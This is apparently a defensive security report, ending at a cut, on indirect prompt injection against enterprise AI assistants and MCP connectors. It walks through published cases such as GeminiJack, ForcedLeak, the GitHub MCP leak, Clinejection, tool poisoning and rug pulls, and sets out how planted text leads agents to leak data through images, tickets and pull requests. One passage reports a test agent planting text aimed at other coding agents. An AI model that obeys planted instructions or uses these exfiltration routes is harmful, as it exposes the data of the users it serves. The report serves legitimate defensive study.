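A year later, in August 2025, the security company Zenity used a document to steal data through ChatGPT's connector for Google Drive. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the attacker hides instructions in an ordinary-looking file, and the victim uploads the file to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. ChatGPT instead searches the victim's Drive for API keys and puts them in the address of an image. The victim's browser sends the keys out when it loads the image.

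Published accounts differ on how the file reached the victim. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with the victim was enough, without any action by the victim. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) reproduces a description in which either the attacker shares the file to the victim's Drive or the victim puts it there.

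A malicious file is more likely to reach the model if the user uploads it for a summary, because it then goes to the model directly. A file that is only shared must first appear in the search results, like any other document. In Zenity's version, the search came after the model had received the file, and the attack used it to find the victim's secrets in the Drive.

OpenAI already checked image addresses before displaying images, and the check stopped Zenity's first attempt but not a later one. Zenity does not describe a fix. It demonstrated the attack only through Google Drive, but argues that it would also work through connectors to SharePoint, OneDrive and GitHub. Zenity also warns that insiders could plant instructions in every document they can edit and wait for colleagues to upload one.

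### GeminiJack

GeminiJack, which Noma Security made public on 8 December 2025, had a wider reach. It affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and Vertex AI Search, a Google platform for building search tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that administrators choose in advance which sources the assistant may search, which it can then access for every question. The sources could include Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs.

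An attacker could plant text in any of these by sending an email or invitation, or by sharing a document. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* gives Noma's example, in which the attacker shares a document about budgets without triggering a notification. When an employee later asks Gemini to show the company's budgets, the search selects the attacker's document because it matches the question. The employee never has to open it.

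The planted text then made Gemini search the employee's other sources for terms the attacker had chosen, such as "confidential" or "salary". Gemini put the results in an image address, and the employee's browser sent them to the attacker. The employee still received the budget information.

This second search made GeminiJack more dangerous than EchoLeak, which exposed only what was already in the context window. In GeminiJack, a question about budgets could expose legal documents or old emails that the employee had permission to read.

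News reports differ on when Noma told Google about the flaw. SecurityWeek gives May 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* give June. SC Media reports that the two companies had resolved it by November. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw.

Google changed how Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise work with their search and indexing systems, and fully separated the two products. Noma claims in its blog post that the fix addresses the core confusion between instructions and content. That would achieve more than blocking the image, but outsiders cannot check it. Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know which changes Google had made.

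### Why internal text is not always trusted text

Companies tend to think of email as coming from outside and of the wiki as their own. In all three cases, however, the planted text was in a place that an employee would call internal: a channel in the company's Slack, a file in the user's own Drive, a document in the company's Google account. Outsiders' text gets into such places in several ordinary ways:

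- Guest editors. Contractors, clients and partner companies often have accounts that let them edit a project's pages or post in its channels, and they may keep those accounts after the project ends.
- External shares. A supplier can share a document with an employee, and the assistant may then search it along with the employee's own files.
- Imported pages. Employees copy text from manuals, websites and older wikis. The page history then shows the employee who pasted the text, not the person who wrote it.
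- Comments. Someone who can't change a page may still be able to comment on it, and a connector may retrieve the comments with the page.

The assistant itself can also spread planted text. Håkon Måløy's blog post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) reports on planted text in Word documents that spread through Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the attack works. A user has Copilot work on a report using a document that contains hidden instructions. Copilot changes the figures in the report and copies the hidden instructions into the finished file. When someone uses that file for another report, the attack can repeat.

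The harm here is the altered report itself. The attacker only needs to get the first document to someone who will use it with Copilot. Honest employees create every later document, so checking who created a file would not reveal where the instructions came from. Måløy and Microsoft coordinated for 144 days before publication. Constantin reports that Microsoft made two fixes in that time and that neither closed the underlying flaw.

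### Permission to read and trust in an author

Access control determines who may read a document, which is a matter of confidentiality. Prompt injection raises a question of integrity, namely whether the people who wrote a passage should be able to influence what the assistant does. A document usually has one list of readers, but a dozen people may have written its passages, and the list gives no information about those authors.

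Checking permissions before a search stops the assistant from showing an employee the salaries of colleagues, and it limits what an attack can steal to what the victim can read. But it does little to keep planted text out, because the attacker often sets the permissions on that text. The attacker in the Slack case made the channel public, and the attacker in the GeminiJack example shared the budget document with the employee, both so that the victim's assistant would have access.

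Permissions can even make planted text easier to retrieve. Suppose a company has twenty good documents on a planned merger, and a junior employee may read only one of them. If the system removes the rest before ranking the results, a planted document about the merger has only one other document on the subject to outrank. None of these studies measured this effect, but it follows from how top-k selection works.

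Companies could let the assistant search only spaces where a few known people can write, such as the official policy pages. This would have kept out a one-person Slack channel and a stranger's shared document. But it would also make the assistant much less useful, because current project notes and answers to odd technical questions tend to be in the chat channels and pages that everyone edits. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off on the web, where removing all user-generated content blocked their attack but made the agents' reports worse.

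A less drastic approach is to keep those sources and record where each passage came from, so that the assistant can read a stranger's text without being able to act on it. For a wiki, that record would have to cover individual passages and comments, and stay attached when text is copied. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a case in which the data stolen through Atlassian's Rovo assistant included both wiki documents and tickets, which can have very different authors even when the same employees may read them.

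## Support tickets, web forms and code issues

Help desks, website sales forms and public bug trackers exist to take messages from strangers. A company can keep outside email or guest edits away from its assistant and lose some usefulness, but a support assistant has nothing to work on if it can't read customers' tickets.

### The gap between the writer's rights and the reader's rights

In all of these places, the public may write and an assistant with staff access reads. Let W be the data that the writer of a ticket may read, and R the data that the assistant may read while it works on that ticket. The data at risk is then

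R \ W

which means everything in R that is not also in W. To collect any of it, the attacker needs an exit, such as a place where the assistant can write and the attacker can read.

Suppose a customer can see their own 3 tickets, while an assistant running with a support agent's rights can see all 40,000. Text planted in a ticket could then expose 39,997 tickets that the customer can't read. If the company keeps its tickets in Zendesk and connects the same assistant to its Confluence wiki, planted text could also expose every page on the wiki, although the same people can file tickets as before. If the assistant ran with the customer's own rights instead, planted text could steal nothing that the customer couldn't already read. But the assistant could no longer look up a known fault in the internal wiki, which may be why the company installed it.

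The same gap exists for actions, because a customer can comment on one ticket but a support agent can issue refunds and change other people's records.

Between May and September 2025, researchers published four demonstrations of this pattern, each on a different company's product.

### Tickets in Jira Service Management

Atlassian launched its MCP server in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. The server connects assistants to Atlassian's products, including the wiki Confluence and the help desk Jira Service Management. In *Cato CTRL Threat Research* the following month, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the network security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack that began with an ordinary support ticket.

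The attacker was an outsider who could do little more than file a ticket, and planted instructions in one. A support engineer then had Claude Sonnet process the ticket through Atlassian's MCP server, which the attacker never connected to. The assistant followed the planted instructions, fetched internal help-desk data using the engineer's permissions, and wrote the data into the ticket, where the attacker could read it.

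The ticket therefore carried the injected instructions in and the data out. Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with some of the email attacks by restricting links and images, but those restrictions would not stop this attack, because a ticket system is meant to send text back to the customer.

Waizel and colleagues also outline a longer attack, which they did not carry out. An attacker takes over the email account of a partner company that is allowed to file requests, then plants text in one request to get a malicious link posted as a comment on every open ticket. An employee would still have to click the link, but would see it in a comment on an internal ticket.

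Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, points out that Atlassian had advertised its server as keeping within users' permissions. The attack did keep within them, since the engineer had permission for everything the assistant did. In a note to customers, Atlassian lists prompt injection among the possible risks of using MCP clients and warns that letting agents act for people through MCP "carries inherent risks". Customers therefore take on this risk when they connect an assistant.

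Waizel and colleagues report no fix. They write that the risk is "not about a specific vendor" and suggest either blocking tool calls that create or edit anything or raising an alert when one occurs. Cato sells a product that enforces such rules. Blocking these calls would have stopped the demonstration, but it would also stop an assistant from replying to tickets.

Malicious text in a ticket can expose data outside the ticket system. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs reported that planted text had reached the coding agent Cursor through a Jira connector (Snyk, 2025). A coding agent may have access to passwords and keys on a developer's computer, which help-desk permissions don't cover.

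### A support ticket in a Supabase database

Supabase provides databases for people building apps. In July 2025, General Analysis showed how a customer's support ticket could expose an entire Supabase database. Willison (2025) describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest tickets, which it reads through Supabase's MCP server. One ticket contains planted instructions, and Cursor follows them by copying private data from elsewhere in the database into the ticket's message thread, where the customer can see it.

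The assistant can read everything, not just the one conversation the customer can see. Willison notes that this one MCP server met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, so the attack needed no second connector.

Supabase's row-level security rules determine which rows of a database each user may see. The assistant used an account called "service_role", which is exempt from those rules. General Analysis described this as bypassing row-level security. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) disputes the word "bypassing", arguing that the rules remain in force and that the server was running with higher privileges. Both descriptions are accurate, but the difference matters little to a customer whose data is in the table, because the rules do not restrict the assistant's account.

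Supabase disclosed more about its own defences. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to manipulate. It had also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. In a section of its post headed "Where We Got It Wrong", Supabase concluded that guardrails alone are not enough.

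The post's main recommendation is that developers never connect an agent to a production database, the live one that holds real customers' data. This is sound advice, but the post acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database or security team, which makes them the users least likely to follow it.

Supabase reported no case of a customer losing data this way. At the time, it published the MCP server's code for others to run but did not host the server itself. Its later documentation describes a hosted version with a read-only mode and a choice of which groups of tools to switch on. Read-only mode would have prevented the leak in this demonstration, because the data left when the assistant wrote to the ticket. Supabase still ranked prompt injection as the main concern in that mode, and a coding agent usually has other ways to send data out.

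### A sales form in Salesforce

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of customers and deals. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public website and turns each submission into a sales lead in the CRM. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives the example of conference attendees filling in such a form.

In the ForcedLeak attack, found by Noma Security, the attacker planted text in a Web-to-Lead form. The text had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, an ordinary question about the lead. The agent could then read other CRM records and send data out. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on, and had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

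Someone who fills in a lead form cannot read the record it creates, so an attacker needed another way to get data out. Noma found that Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so an outsider could have taken it over and used it to receive the data.

Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had secured the domain again and begun enforcing "Trusted URLs", which stops Agentforce from sending data to addresses outside an approved list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes the same two fixes. The flaw became public on 25 September, and none of these reports describes an actual theft.

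Salesforce treated ForcedLeak as a flaw in its product and issued patches. Both fixes were meant to stop data from leaving, but the form still accepted text from anyone, and the agent still read it. Hackread also relays advice to check existing leads for unusual submissions, which is worth doing because planted text can stay in a CRM as long as the company keeps the record.

### A public issue on GitHub

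GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Any GitHub user can usually open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes how one issue led an agent to leak the contents of the owner's private repositories.

The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They planted text in an issue on the game, then asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories through GitHub's official MCP server and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Because the game's repository was public, anyone could read the pull request. It revealed the names of private projects and the fictional owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

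An attentive user could have stopped this, because Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks for approval of each tool call by default. But Invariant Labs observes that many users choose to always allow calls and stop watching.

Invariant Labs called the problem architectural rather than a flaw in GitHub's code, and wrote that GitHub could not fix it by patching the server. It proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the agent from moving from the game's repository to the private ones. The rule would make work harder for developers who regularly use several repositories, and Invariant Labs sells the software that enforces it.

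In August, GitHub (2025) changed the server anyway, so that it scans tool calls involving public repositories and blocks any that contain a secret, such as an access token. GitHub acknowledged that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because the leaked data was a salary and a plan to move abroad.

In December, GitHub (2025) announced an optional Lockdown mode that addresses the gap directly. According to GitHub's documentation, the mode limits what an agent sees in public repositories to issues, comments and other items by people with push access, meaning permission to change the code. A stranger can still open an issue, but the agent does not receive it.

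This is the only one of the four responses that filters text by author. The protection is partial, because someone with push access to a public project may have no right to see the owner's private ones. The filter also removes bug reports from strangers, so a maintainer who wants help sorting them has to turn it off or read them unaided.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) describes a medium-severity bug in lockdown mode that affected servers shared by several users. To decide whether content was safe, the server checked the author's access to the repository. It made this check with the credentials of the first user to connect, even when another user made the request, so it could get the wrong answer.

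### Who is responsible for the fix

| Case | Writer | Reader's rights | Data at risk | Response | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Anyone able to file a ticket | Those of a support engineer | Internal help-desk data | Warning to customers | A risk of using MCP clients |
| Supabase | A customer filing a ticket | The whole database | Any table | Guardrails, and advice to avoid live data | Mostly the customer's set-up |
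| Salesforce | Anyone filling in a lead form | Those of a CRM agent | Customer and sales records | Approved addresses enforced, domain secured | A flaw in the product |
| GitHub | Any GitHub user | Those of the repositories' owner | Private code and personal details | Secret scanning, then Lockdown mode | A risk GitHub reduces and users manage |

How the data left probably explains much of the difference between these positions. Salesforce had a control meant to limit where data could go, and the expired domain was a clear hole in it. In the other three cases, data left through a ticket reply, a database write and a pull request, all of which worked as designed, so a vendor can truthfully say that nothing in its software malfunctioned.

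No single party has all the information needed to prevent the attack. The company that runs the ticket system or code host knows who wrote each piece of text, which let GitHub build Lockdown mode. The application running the assistant has the whole sequence of tool calls, so it can enforce a rule such as one repository per session. Only the customer knows that a particular table holds payroll data, or that a contractor left in March.

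It is reasonable to tell customers to configure their assistants carefully, but less so when the product's advertised use is the dangerous one. Atlassian's server offered ticket summaries, and an engineer could trigger the attack just by requesting a summary of an outsider's ticket.

### Forms and help desks in 2026

Salesforce's lead form was the entry point for at least two more attacks the following year. Capsule Security published one of them, an attack on Agentforce called PipeLeak, in April 2026. It also published an attack on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, that began with a SharePoint form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Salesforce attributed the data exfiltration to how a particular customer had configured the agent, and that Capsule disagreed. Salesforce had taken a different position on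 ForcedLeak. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

SalesBleed, which Zenity Labs had reported to Salesforce in June, was disclosed in September. As with ForcedLeak, a stranger filled in the lead form, and an agent later processed the record during normal work. In the demonstration, the agent leaked company names and deal sizes, and it could have retrieved anything else its search tool could reach. According to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), the data got past Trusted URLs, the control that Salesforce had enforced to fix ForcedLeak. Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August. A year after the ForcedLeak fix, the form and the agent's access still made the attack possible, and Salesforce was still working on blocking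 the data from getting out.

Customer-service chatbots have the same gap in a simpler form, because the stranger talks to the assistant directly. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti who earned over $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in such bots. Some bots could email a transcript of the chat but did not properly check who was asking. De Ceukelaire gained no data, but he got them to send what amounted to phishing messages from the company's own address, which customers trust.

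In June 2026, Willison pointed to reports that hackers had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison comments that this hardly qualifies as prompt injection. It also wasn't indirect. The hackers didn't need to disguise an instruction as data, because the bot could change other people's accounts and accepted requests from anyone.

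### Code hosting in 2026

The GitHub attack demonstrated in 2025 began only when the owner asked about open issues, but many projects now have agents that handle issues automatically. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents as part of a project's automated jobs. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes how an outsider posted an issue in an organisation's public repository and the agent disclosed data from private repositories in the same organisation. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) adds that the vulnerable agents had read access across the organisation and posted the data as public comments. There were no confirmed attacks outside Noma's tests. GitHub recommends Lockdown mode in its documentation to protect agentic workflows.

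Injected text may also come from another AI agent. Willison summarises a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on tests it ran in July 2026, in which agents with internet access mistook real organisations for part of a security exercise. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and planted text in an issue to target other coding agents. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

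An attack involving Cline, an open-source coding tool, did reach users in February 2026. Cline's developers had set up an agent on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine that processed it. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent's formal permissions only let it read the code and write to issues. But its job shared temporary storage with another job that published new versions of the software, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials. For a program that can run commands, R includes everything the program can reach indirectly, so a list of its permissions will understate the gap.

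The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and reported it privately on 1 January. Khan (2026) describes in *Clinejection* several attempts to get an answer before publishing the details on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February, someone used that credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The release was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI assistant, on the computers of people who downloaded it. Cline found no malicious code or theft of user data, so the harm was small, but the same access would have allowed much greater harm.

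Planted text probably started the attack, though nobody has proved it. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan tested the attack only on a copy of the project, so someone else made the release. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's release jobs from 31 January to 3 February and called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but noted that this was unclear. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* includes a timeline in which an account it attributes to the attacker opened and closed test issues on 31 January. If that attribution is right, the attacker was active nine days before Khan's public disclosure, while Khan's private report was still unanswered.

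Cline accepted responsibility, unlike the vendors that pointed to their customers' choices. It wrote that giving a model command-line access while it processes untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has removed the issue-sorting agents, and any replacement will have read access but won't be able to run commands. Its publishing jobs no longer use the shared storage, and they no longer use long-lived credentials for npm, the service that distributes the command-line program.

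## Instructions inside the connector and changes after approval

A connector fetches data such as emails, documents and tickets, but it also supplies text written by its developer. This text enters the context window before the assistant has fetched anything. A company that approves a connector is therefore approving instructions to the model, and the developer may be able to rewrite them later.

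### What a connector adds to the context window

According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), agent software passes a tool's description, input descriptions and responses to the model word for word, without checking them. The model uses the tool's description to decide whether to call the tool, and the input descriptions to decide what to put in the call. MCP sets no limit on a tool description's length or content.

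Some products also accept server instructions, which apply to a whole server instead of a single tool. ChatGPT began reading them in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*.

Developers are supposed to use tool descriptions to steer the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* advises them to explain in each description when the model should use the tool. This makes an attack harder to recognise, because an instruction to call a particular tool is normal there, though it would look suspicious in a customer's ticket.

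PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* gives a borderline example. The Aleph connector includes server instructions for the assistant to submit feedback through an Aleph tool whenever a tool gives poor results. The feedback is presumably meant to improve the product, but PromptArmor notes that it could contain sensitive data from the user's work.

### Tool poisoning and the rug pull

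Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) was the first public report of tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. The researchers connected the coding assistant Cursor to a server they had written, which offered a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. The tool's description made Cursor read login keys and connector settings on the user's computer and pass them to the tool as an extra input.

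The tool call itself carried the data out, so the attack needed no link or image. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid part of the input, including the keys.

In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to their own server and to a trusted one that could send email. The description of their tool contained a rule about the trusted server's mail tool, and Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Cursor did not have to call the attacker's tool. This attack, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing, works because the descriptions from all connected servers are in the same context window.

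Invariant Labs also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server changes its description from harmless to malicious after the user approves it. It reported no fixes, but recommended that applications show users the full descriptions and store a hash of each one (a short code calculated from the text) to detect any later change.

Far fewer people can plant instructions in a connector's descriptions than in a support ticket, because anyone can file a ticket but only the connector's developer, or someone who has taken over the developer's systems, can rewrite the descriptions. But the attack on Cline showed that outsiders can obtain a developer's publishing credentials, and a malicious description could reach every user of the connector at once.

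In June 2026, Microsoft described how a rug pull might work in a finance department. The department approves an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details and connects it to an agent that can also read invoices. The service's developer then changes the tool's description, but not its name or the summary users see. When an analyst next asks about a supplier, the agent collects unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the service with the usual request. Every step is within the agent's permissions, and the analyst receives a normal answer.

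Microsoft writes that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it doesn't name any victims or give a count. It advises companies to review changes to a tool description as carefully as changes to the agent's system instructions.

### PromptArmor's census

PromptArmor tracked the ChatGPT and Claude connector directories from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed. Some of the changes involved OAuth scopes, the named permissions, such as reading mail, that a user or administrator grants to a connector.

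| Change | Count |
|---|---|
| Tools added to live connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed their inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began to inject server instructions | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the address they communicate through | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to write | 21 |
| Existing tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |
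| Connectors that gained a new way to display output | 8 |

The 21 read-only connectors are a small group, but changes to them could invalidate an earlier security decision. A reviewer may have approved such a connector because it could not send, edit or delete anything. Once it can send messages, an attacker who plants text in another source has a new way to get data out.

Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. The number labeled "destructive", which marks actions such as deleting or overwriting files, rose from zero to four. The connector also began to inject server instructions. A company that had approved it in mid-May had reviewed at most a third of the tools it offered six weeks later.

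Dropbox's scopes rose from zero to eight, but its access may not have grown. A connector needs some permission to read someone's files, so the zero probably means that Dropbox's connector did not list any scopes. When a connector lists none, Anthropic explains, Claude requests the scopes published by the service's authorization server. Those may be broader than the connector needs, so listing eight could even have narrowed its access.

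Some developers of the 283 connectors with new server instructions may have written them earlier for other assistants, because ChatGPT had only just begun to read such instructions.

The directories themselves grew quickly over the same period:

| | ChatGPT, start | ChatGPT, end | Claude, start | Claude, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 1,014 | 1,933 | 428 | 535 |
| Tools | 7,148 | 20,214 | 5,905 | 7,750 |
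| Average tools per connector | 7.05 | 10.46 | 14.65 | 15.38 |
| Share of tools that can write | 27.6% | 31.5% | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The two directories held 1,442 connectors at the start, so many of the 2,517 probably joined partway through and had less time to change. A connector that was live throughout probably had a more than 37% chance of changing.

The "every 9 minutes" figure in the title is less informative. It implies about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the published categories add up to about 3,900, and PromptArmor does not explain the difference. A few vendors also account for much of the total. Datadog's connectors alone had 310 changes, and 63% of all connectors had none.

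### Whether the changes are attacks

PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it benefits if companies find these numbers alarming. The company does not identify any of the changes as an attack. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which draws on the version histories of 515 MCP servers, includes rewritten descriptions and added tools among the ordinary ways servers evolve.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), an independent study, also found frequent changes in the official MCP registry, where anyone can publish a server. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their listed description, software packages or address. In 40.6%, the description or destination had changed at least once while the identifiers stayed the same. The addresses of 370 servers had moved to a different host. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry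 nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found slower change. About 11.9% of records changed within 30 days, but only 3.3% of descriptions did. The registry's descriptions are blurbs of up to 100 characters about a whole server. It does not store the tool descriptions that the model reads, so neither study can confirm or contradict PromptArmor's count of 1,127 rewrites.

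Two searches for malicious tool descriptions found none. Kraishan's scanner detected no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, but it checked only for obvious cases like those in published demonstrations and would have missed disguised instructions. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it examined, so the result covers fewer than 14,353 servers.

Lusk (2026), in *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It*, manually checked the seven servers that a scanner had flagged and did not confirm poisoning in any of them. Two were security tools whose descriptions contained an attack phrase because the tools searched for it, so a scanner's flag alone does not establish an attack. Lusk found missing authentication in 53% of servers and considers such ordinary flaws a more pressing problem.

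Openly malicious descriptions therefore appear to be very rare, and most of the rewrites in PromptArmor's census were probably harmless. But Kraishan and Lusk scanned published source code, and a server that runs on its developer's computers can send a description that differs from the one in that code. A rug pull depends on such a difference between what a reviewer saw and what the model later receives.

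### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle changes

Around the time of the census, OpenAI locked the names and descriptions of a published app's tools until a new version passed review, according to guidelines that a developer quotes in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. Another developer, jbrodriguez, complained in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* that a small change to one description had not appeared in ChatGPT, and OpenAI replied that this was expected. Many of the ChatGPT changes that PromptArmor counted should therefore have passed OpenAI's review. But customers rarely received a notice or a request to approve the connector again, so PromptArmor's objection still applies to them.

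OpenAI has since moved to what it calls "continuous review", in which it scans published servers daily, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. If a developer rewrites a description, ChatGPT keeps using the old one until the new one passes automated checks, and new tools stay unavailable until they pass too. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a developer must submit a new plugin (the package in which OpenAI now distributes connectors) to move a server to a different host. This rule would catch the kind of move that Kraishan found in 370 servers.

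Anthropic leaves more to the developer. In July 2026, its *Manage your listing after publishing* described an MCP server as "a live API" whose tools a developer could change without resubmission or scheduled re-review. Anthropic still doesn't require resubmission for such changes, although it scans every update to the plugins in its directory.

Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions or interfere with other tools, and its directory policy provides for "initial and ongoing reviews". But it warns that even its "Verified" label is not a security audit and that tools can change after review, and it advises users to watch for unexpected behaviour.

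ChatGPT has stricter controls for servers that companies choose and connect themselves. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, it keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools until an administrator reviews an update, and the review marks changes to existing tools. But ChatGPT does not alert administrators when an app needs review, so they have to remember to check.

At the census average, a company with 30 connectors would have had about 13 rewritten descriptions and 20 new tools to review in six weeks, which is manageable if someone tells the company what has changed. PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to estimate the risk of future ones. But Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of registry servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next, because most of those servers had no earlier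 change on record. Bharti recommends comparing hashes instead, so that any change to a description triggers a new check.

OpenAI stores a tool's approved definition but sends every tool call to the developer's live server, where new code takes effect before any scan. Without changing its name or description, a tool can therefore start to store data it previously discarded, or pass that data to another company.

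### Connectors that call a second AI service

Some connectors already send data to another company's AI model. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* assessed all 7,517 tools on the 487 connectors then in Claude's directory. It judged 386 tools (5%), on 189 connectors (39%), "highly likely" to use a second AI service. The largest groups of these tools generate content (109 tools), search by meaning (85) and summarise or answer questions (81). PromptArmor does not report having traced any requests, so these figures rest on judgements about what the tools do.

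This makes security reviews harder because approving Claude and Zoom, for example, is no longer enough. When Claude searches meetings through Zoom's connector, Zoom may pass the query to any of twelve outside AI providers, according to PromptArmor. Each provider may have its own rules on where it processes data, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains models on it. *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, relays Anthropic's warning that Claude's regional settings do not apply to connected services. Zoom could also switch to a different model without changing anything in the connector.

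A company that already uses Zoom's AI features may have approved those providers. But Claude writes the search query, which can include details from an email or document that Zoom never held.

Planted text can also target a second model, although PromptArmor did not test this. Box's connector has tools that use Box AI to answer questions about documents. If a document contains planted text, Box's model reads it, and Claude receives an answer instead of the document. A filter that checks what Claude receives might find nothing suspicious, even if the planted text shaped the answer.

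## How stolen data leaves the assistant

Even if planted text gets past every filter, the attacker gets no data unless it reaches a place they can read. Vendors have made many of their fixes at this last step. For example, OpenAI restricted the addresses that ChatGPT may open, and Salesforce enforced a list of approved addresses. Each fix blocked only some of the routes by which data can leave.

### The kinds of exit

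Stolen data usually leaves the way it did in EchoLeak, inside a request for a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that servers commonly log the addresses they receive, so an attacker can read the data in the log even if the server sends nothing back.

The exits in published attacks differ mainly in which program sends the data and what has to happen first.

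| Exit | What sends the data | What has to happen after the model's output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and link previews | The user's browser or a chat service | Nothing more than displaying the output | EchoLeak |
| Ordinary links | The user's browser | The user clicks | Slack AI |
| Web searches and page fetches | Usually the AI provider's servers | Nothing, unless the user must approve | ShadowLeak |
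| Replies and outgoing mail | The ticket or mail system | Nothing, unless the user must approve | The Jira ticket attack |
| Generated files | Software that processes the file | The software follows a link in the file | ReLeak |
| Sharing permissions | The file store | The attacker downloads the file | Copilot Cowork |
| Code with network access | The computer running the code | Nothing | ReLeak |

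The same output can be harmless in one program and leak data in another. Chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in a conversation to show a title and a picture. Willison (2024) pointed out that this lets data escape through a link that nobody clicks. PromptArmor later warned about agents used through chat apps and reported that OpenClaw was exposed by default on Telegram.

Outgoing messages can leak data even if none of them goes to the attacker. In May, Willison (2026) discussed an attack on Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent. The agent's messages could contain images from outside websites, so data could escape when the user opened a message. OneDrive, Microsoft's file store, can also create download links that work without a login, and planted text could make the agent leak them. A web address only has room for a password or a few sentences of stolen text, but if that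 text is a download link, the attacker can get a whole file.

### Why a "read-only" tool can be an exit

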